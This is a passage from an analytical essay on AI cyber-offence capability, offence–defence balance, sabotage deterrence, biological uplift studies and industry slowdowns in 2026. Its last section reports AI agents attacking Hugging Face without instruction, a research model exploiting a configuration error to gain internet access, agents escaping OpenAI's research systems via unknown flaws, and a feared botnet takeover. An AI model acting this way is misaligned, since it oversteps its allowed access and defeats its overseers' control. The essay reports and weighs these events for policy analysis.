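Cyber ability therefore seems to have improved along a steepening trend, with a real jump in the spring of 2026 that the tests can't measure well. Weaker forms of the ability appeared first, as the process view predicts. Models went from apprentice tasks to expert tasks, then to a weakly defended network and then to a hardened one. But the last two stages were only five months apart, from the release of Mythos Preview to that of GPT-6 Astra, and AISI needed those same five months to build the harder test.

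### How many flaws defenders have fixed

The skills that help attackers also help defenders find flaws first, but a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software within about a month. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that security was now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

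The problem is clearest in open-source software, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects by then, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since its first reports were still within the 90 days that developers normally get before a flaw becomes public.

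Anthropic (2026) has since published running totals for everything its models found in open-source projects. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
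| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms reviewed some of Claude's candidates and confirmed 94% of them. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. The true share may be higher, because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an outside review may be mistaken, and Anthropic can miss patches released without an announcement. About 28,000 candidates had not been sent to an outside firm or a maintainer. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws before maintainers patch them.

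A count by the security company VulnCheck looks worse. Using Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project, it found that maintainers had fixed 202 flaws, or 0.8% of the 26,153 candidates. That percentage is unfair to maintainers, because most of the candidates had never been reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because Anthropic found many duplicates and stopped counting them. This revision partly supports Schneier's complaint that outsiders have to take the numbers on trust.

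Organisations that repair their own code patch it much faster than open-source maintainers do. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Businesses using Anthropic's security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole record up to November. AI can also write some of the patches, as the systems in DARPA's competition did in 45 minutes. Open-source projects are slower mostly because too few people can check a report, approve a change and make sure it breaks nothing else.

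In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average is too optimistic for the flaws still unpatched, because it can only include those that maintainers had already fixed, which were probably the easiest or most urgent. Once a patch exists, each user still has to install it. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

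## Whether attack beats defence by enough to stop every rival

By the end of 2026, AI could take over a hardened network that nobody was watching, and it found flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers could patch them. To end all rival AI development, a leader would also have to beat companies and governments that defend themselves with their own AI, and the damage would have to last.

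Political scientists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence–defence balance*. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this balance depends on what the attacker wants, who the two sides are and how they fight. Attack may be far easier than defence for a criminal who wants data from one careless business, but far harder for a company that wants to shut down every AI project on Earth.

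### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. In their model of cyber attack, a system contains N flaws that nobody has found yet. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

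S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes four times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
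| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, because a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one covers the whole border.

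Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as extra effort by both attackers and defenders. AI could therefore favour attackers for a while and defenders later, when even an attacker with four times the defender's resources would have no flaws left to exploit. But the defender has to find almost every flaw to get there, since finding 99% of the flaws in a system with 1,000 still leaves ten.

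The model also treats a flaw as gone once the defender finds it, but maintainers had not patched most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2026. Much open-source software is probably still in the part of the table where more searching helps the attacker, although nobody knows how many flaws remain in any large program.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for a decisive act. One is that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show helps the defender. But a leader with much stronger AI could find flaws that its rival's AI could never recognise. If two of the ten flaws were of this kind, the leader could still exploit them however long the rival searched. A large enough lead could therefore stop the balance from ever turning in the defender's favour.

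The other assumption is that no new flaws appear. AI now writes most of the code at some companies, and new code brings new mistakes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to create more products to defend, and more complex ones, but thinks it may also help people design safer systems. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that keep arriving. In one version, for defenders to keep up, attackers' activity has to grow more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits grows without limit.

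The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It points out that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, while attackers can use tools that often fail.

Physical attacks may follow a different pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider missiles fired at a ship that has one interceptor for each of them. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of success and every missile that gets through hits, the ship takes, on average, one hit from ten missiles and 100 from 1,000. Firing many more interceptors probably wouldn't solve this, because they would get in one another's way. So even if AI eventually makes software very secure, the buildings that house AI may become easier to destroy as both sides arm.

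### What the leader needs beyond entry

Besides breaking into a rival's computers, a leader attempting a decisive act has to reach every rival, do damage that lasts despite repairs, survive retaliation and stop the rivals from starting again.

Stopping every rival is difficult because one failure may be enough to ruin the plan. Six developers passed GPT-5's score within ten months of its release, and some dangerous projects might belong to governments. If the leader had a 95% chance of disabling each of ten projects, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 60% chance of disabling them all. With 20 projects, the chance would be 36%. Real attempts would not be independent. A flaw in software that every project uses could expose them all at once, while an early failed attempt could alert the other projects.

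Even a government acting on its own territory might struggle to stop an AI quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American authorities could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to a system that had escaped its operator's control. An attacker could ignore the law but would face some of the same physical problems. Officials might be unable to locate the hardware, and in two recent cases backup generators or other on-site power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

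Damage to AI projects may also be temporary. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that companies can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Destroying chips would do more lasting harm than deleting files, since only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips. But a rival that lost its chips would still have its researchers, and chip factories could resupply it unless the leader controlled or destroyed those too.

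A temporary delay could still be valuable if the leader used it well. Suppose a rival is four months behind, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and an attack sets the rival back a year. The rival is then 16 months behind, and the leader's advantage has grown from twofold to sixteenfold. The leader could use that larger advantage to attack again, but this would be a long campaign of sabotage, and after the first attack the rivals would expect the next one. To keep rivals from restarting, the leader would have to watch and control the world's chips for as long as the danger lasted, a job that MIRI's draft treaty gives to a coalition of states.

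Retaliation is the hardest of these problems when the victim has nuclear weapons, because a failed decisive act could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably protect their nuclear forces from AI-assisted attack well enough to strike back. They also point out that a 2018 American policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike seems worthwhile. Leaving out a fixed cost, the attacker gains on average only if

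V > D × (1 − π) / π

where V is the value of winning, D is the cost of the retaliation that follows a failure, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can be used. If π is 10%, the prize has to be worth nine times the cost of retaliation. If π is 50%, it only has to be worth as much. For most governments no prize is large enough, so a secure arsenal deters attack. But someone who is convinced that a rival's AI will kill everyone may value success at least as much as they fear a nuclear war, and by this formula they would attack at even odds. Deterrence therefore works least well against the people who most believe in the case for a decisive act.

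### Stuxnet

The best-known attempt to stop a dangerous programme with software is Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe it as an American and Israeli attack that used four zero-days in Windows. Iran has acknowledged that software caused problems in some of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but has not confirmed that the software was Stuxnet.

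Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated Stuxnet's damage from international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. These machines normally broke at a rate of up to 10% a year, so the loss was a little more than a bad year's breakage. The plant's design let staff replace them quickly. Output of enriched uranium rose significantly in the same months and stayed at the higher level, though it remained far below what the machines should have produced.

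Estimates of the delay differ widely. A German consultant, one of the first to analyse Stuxnet, put it at two years and called the attack "nearly as effective as a military strike", according to The Daily Beast's *Computer Virus Delayed Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Iran Times quotes a later report from Albright's institute, which concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but did not stop it or even delay the build-up of enriched uranium. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) considers the evidence of any serious effect inconclusive and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. The inspectors' figures make a two-year delay hard to believe, at least for uranium enrichment.

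The Stuxnet attackers had several advantages that a company planning a decisive act would lack. They had one main target, Iran was much weaker than the United States, and it did not respond with a war. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from the case that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones and that attacks on this scale are harder than people generally think. Stuxnet also spread well beyond its target, and Albright and colleagues worried that hostile countries might copy it or feel entitled to retaliate.

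Stuxnet is weaker evidence that a sudden attack on everything would fail, because it hid its own activity and may have been meant to break only a limited number of machines without being noticed. Albright and colleagues say it failed if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a time if the goal was to slow the plant down. Advanced AI chips would also be much harder to replace than the centrifuges, which Iran could make itself.

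### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the ease of sabotage will prevent anyone from gaining dominance through AI. In their view, if a rival were building a superintelligence that could dominate a state, that state would threaten to sabotage the project and, if necessary, do so. The rival would expect this and hold back. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

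A decisive act is the kind of bid for dominance that this threat is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. States that owned or protected dangerous projects would be no more reassured by a company's promise to use its AI only to stop those projects.

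The critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments may also fail to see how far a rival has got. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the threat can work only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress before anyone builds AI smarter than people. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, thinks self-improving AI might pass through that stage in days or weeks.

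Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They propose that states treat fully automated AI research as the red line and accept some vagueness about where it begins. American generals have never said exactly which cyber attack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. The vagueness seems more dangerous for AI, because research at Anthropic is already partly automated and the automated share is growing, so a government could conclude at almost any time that its rival had crossed the line.

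Another criticism is that sabotage may be too weak a punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the leader spend resources on protection and choose less provocative methods. They hope it would prevent a destabilising race for "some years", while states built better ways to check on one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI and calls a permanent halt implausible. It adds that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by cyber attack or other covert means, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

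Others at RAND want to make sabotage less attractive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. If resilience works for the United States, it should also work for a rival that fears a decisive act.

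### Easy sabotage threatens the leader too

The leader is at least as exposed to physical attack as its rivals. The Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is at a known address, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. These attacks show that cheap drones can reach very expensive computing sites, though the sites were in the Gulf rather than the United States, and no lasting loss of AI capability has come to light.

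The leader also has to stop every rival, while a single rival may be enough to stop the leader. If each of five rivals had an independent 30% chance of seriously setting the leader back, the leader would have a 17% chance of escaping all five. A rival could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model, which Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably do against the security in place in early 2025.

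States are already considering such attacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes discusses cyber sabotage and, as the most dangerous option, missile strikes. Chinese planners can consider the same options against American projects.

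The offence premise therefore requires that the leader can disable every rival while no rival can disable the leader, which is more than a general advantage for attackers. If rivals can rebuild their data centres and move their training, as the critics of MAIM say, then a decisive act fails for the same reason that deterrence does. But if data centres are easy to destroy for good, the leader may lose its own before it is ready to act. The evidence from Stuxnet and the Gulf is consistent with a situation that is awkward for the leader, where sabotage can delay a project and provoke its owner but can't end the project.

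### Means that no present system has

Advocates of a decisive act can reply that all this concerns familiar weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technology that lets both sides do more of the same from technology that changes how an existing kind of conflict works or creates a new one. Their model of a finite stock of flaws covers only the first kind. The tiny machines in Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" would create a new kind of conflict, and rivals would have no defence ready. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a state with sole access to superintelligence might develop new weapons so much faster than everyone else that even nuclear deterrence would fail.

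This reply could be right. Nobody in 1930 could have worked out how to defend a city against an atomic bomb by studying artillery. We can't test the reply with the evidence up to 2026, because no developer has had AI far stronger than everyone else's. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed to disable a well-defended company, we would learn little about what a superintelligence could do, and if it succeeded, that would not show that a superintelligence could disable every company and army at once and keep them from starting again.

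The reply also makes the argument's other premises harder to satisfy. If only a superintelligence could invent the necessary weapons, the control and lead premises would both have to hold until AI reached that level. The leader would also need time to build and deploy the weapons. During that time, its data centres would still be ordinary buildings at known addresses, and its rivals would still have the missiles, spies and cyber weapons they have now.

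## What biological uplift studies show

Evidence from biology bears mostly on whether a decisive act is needed, and hardly at all on whether a leader could carry one out. If AI let a small group start a pandemic, any careless developer or downloadable model would threaten the whole world.

Researchers measure this danger as *biological uplift*, or how much more successful a person is at biological tasks with access to an AI model than with other resources such as the internet.

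### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives the general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no dependable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

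Bostrom points out that the more harm a single successful attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

A small uplift could therefore matter. Suppose 100 groups try to cause such a disaster and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. It rises to 13% if AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to 63% if AI makes each group ten times as likely.

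Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical, and writes in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with germs, bombs or computers. Successful biological attacks are very rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says this is partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give that expertise to malicious people who are otherwise average. Past attacks are weak evidence about that, because nobody had help from AI then.

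### The first studies found little

Two studies published in January 2024 found no statistically significant uplift from large language models (LLMs). In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three planned a biological attack. According to Walsh (2024), 15 teams took part across four scenarios. Every team had internet access, and two teams in each scenario also had an LLM. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. Walsh thinks this conclusion may go too far, because the study tested only people's ability to produce a plan. The study also had too few teams to detect most effects that weren't very large.

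OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Specialists graded the written answers out of ten without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with 100 participants only a very large gain could have been. OpenAI called the uplift mild at most, and noted that information alone isn't enough to make a weapon.

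### Better scores and stricter safeguards

AI then became much better at written questions. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. About three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The newest models in 2026 scored 55 to 61%, about as well as teams of the top virologists.

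The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Scores from different developers aren't always comparable, because Beam's score covers only the 107 questions that don't need images.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge in eight groups of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that both had taken. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Nearly 90% of participants said they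 had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This effect is large but comes from few people. Ten participants answered all the multiple-choice and written questions, so the results depend heavily on how those ten used AI. Another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each.

Anthropic ran trials with novices before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, although some uplift studies before theirs had only eight to ten participants. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards than its earlier models had.

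In June 2025, OpenAI told reporters that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2025). Google also strengthened its safeguards that year. According to Hindustan Times, the three companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That possibility is a sensible basis for a safety threshold, but it doesn't show that the models would have enabled someone to succeed who would otherwise have failed.

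### A trial in a real laboratory

All of this evidence comes from people or models answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with physical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

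Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI. The main measure, which the researchers chose before the trial began, was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

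| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
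| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

### Why nine successes can't settle the question

The main measure is too imprecise to show whether AI helped. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and three more would have put the AI group ahead by 9% to 7%. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

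The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant under the test the researchers used. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten would have succeeded, and the difference would not have been significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

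The researchers planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 people and 31. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. They all expected many more successes than there were because they underestimated how hard the tasks would be for novices.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. The model estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit is the same as for the main measure, which was completion of all three core tasks, but this estimate is for a single typical task.

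The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had committed to in advance, but it fits their other findings. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. Mid-2025 AI therefore probably gave novices some help with laboratory work, but it is unlikely to have made them several times as successful.

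That conclusion applies to models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still cites this trial for laboratory tasks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 can't serve as a limit on what newer models do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

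### Why written tests and laboratory work give different answers

One explanation for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and watching rather than by reading. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the AI models often gave wrong information about what to use for it. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to ask for the right ones. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup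 Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

Why the novices failed matters for predicting how much newer models will help. If they failed mainly because they were clumsy, a model with better answers wouldn't help them much, but if the answers were wrong, uplift should grow as models improve. The rise in virology scores suggests models have improved a great deal. The trial gives some support to both explanations but doesn't show how much each contributed.

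People also have trouble using AI well. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture could have helped the model identify what was going wrong. Those who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. By contrast, METR's programmers still thought AI had sped them up after it had slowed them down.

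A real attack would also involve much more than the trial did. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials themselves, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that these extra steps keep the risk low. A project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of success. She concludes that the odds would stay extremely low even if AI helped with some of the steps.

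Her conclusion depends on how many steps AI improves. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at two of the seven steps, the project's chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%, and if it did so at all seven, to 9%. The trial gives little sign that gains build up this way. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated gain for the three core tasks together is 1.32, no larger than for one typical task, and that estimate is very uncertain too.

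### Helping novices and helping experts

Amodei worries about AI helping both novices and experts. Helping novices increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. Far fewer people are experts, but they have less left to learn, and with AI they might do something worse than they could alone.

Experts may well gain more from the same model. The September review argues that people with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised biologists' scores by more than three times as much as students'. However, the biologists used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, and this, rather than their training, may explain their larger gain. In the laboratory trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but nobody in the trial had much experience.

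Specialised models add to what experts can do. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI trained on genetic data to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Studies of novices using chatbots don't measure this kind of ability, so a trial could find no uplift for novices while experts became much more dangerous, or the reverse.

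Uplift for novices matters more to the case for a decisive act than uplift for experts, because states can watch a few hundred experts but not everyone with a laptop. The most extreme possibility is an AI that needs no human partner, but Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

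### Screening, detection and vaccines

Even if AI gave novices a large advantage, that wouldn't mean somebody has to stop every AI project. Bostrom suggests narrower protection for biology, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and having a small number of closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts have given qualified praise to new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA. These controls apply at a step that an attacker may have to pass whatever AI they use. Filters inside AI models are easier to avoid, as Zhang's participants found, and they offer little protection once people can download a similar model.

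Defenders can use AI too. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the intelligence age* proposes giving trusted researchers access to its models, developing medical treatments faster, and building earlier warning systems. The British government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. Hindustan Times also reports RAND's advice that governments combine limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence, because no single safeguard is enough.

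So far these are mostly plans, budgets and companies' claims, and there is no trial of defence comparable to the trials of uplift. Defence is also harder in biology than in software. A software company can send a finished patch to every customer within hours, but a vaccine must be tested for safety, manufactured and given to each person. If AI speeds up attackers and vaccine designers equally, the attackers may still gain, because the slowest parts of the response come after the design.

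A decisive act would leave much of this problem in place, because it could hardly reach every model people had already downloaded. Screening DNA orders would help even against those models if nearly every supplier in the world took part. That would require governments to agree, though on something much smaller than a halt to AI.

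## Whether warnings brought restraint and whether the systems kept to their orders

Screening DNA orders requires governments to agree on something fairly small. Whether they would agree to more depends on how they and the AI companies respond to warnings. They got a serious warning in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Critch's plan relies on outsiders responding to visible dangers like this, while Yudkowsky expects people to respond too weakly and too late.

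### Promises before and after the attack

Competition had weakened one promise months earlier, in February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The 2026 race was so close that this condition would rarely hold.

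People inside the companies then asked for rules that would cover everyone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order did not require testing for risks from cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that in June Amodei wanted this testing to be mandatory. In July, AI company employees asked in a letter for government support for an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this phrase to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide.

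After the attack, the companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

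Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a group of agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

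Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. He wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

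OpenAI had to act on its endorsement about a week later, when one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

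### What a delay is worth

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

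The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it.

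Lifland expects more from the waiting period, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. He estimates that applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay automated research by about two months and the office-work AI by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a speculative model and have wide uncertainty ranges.

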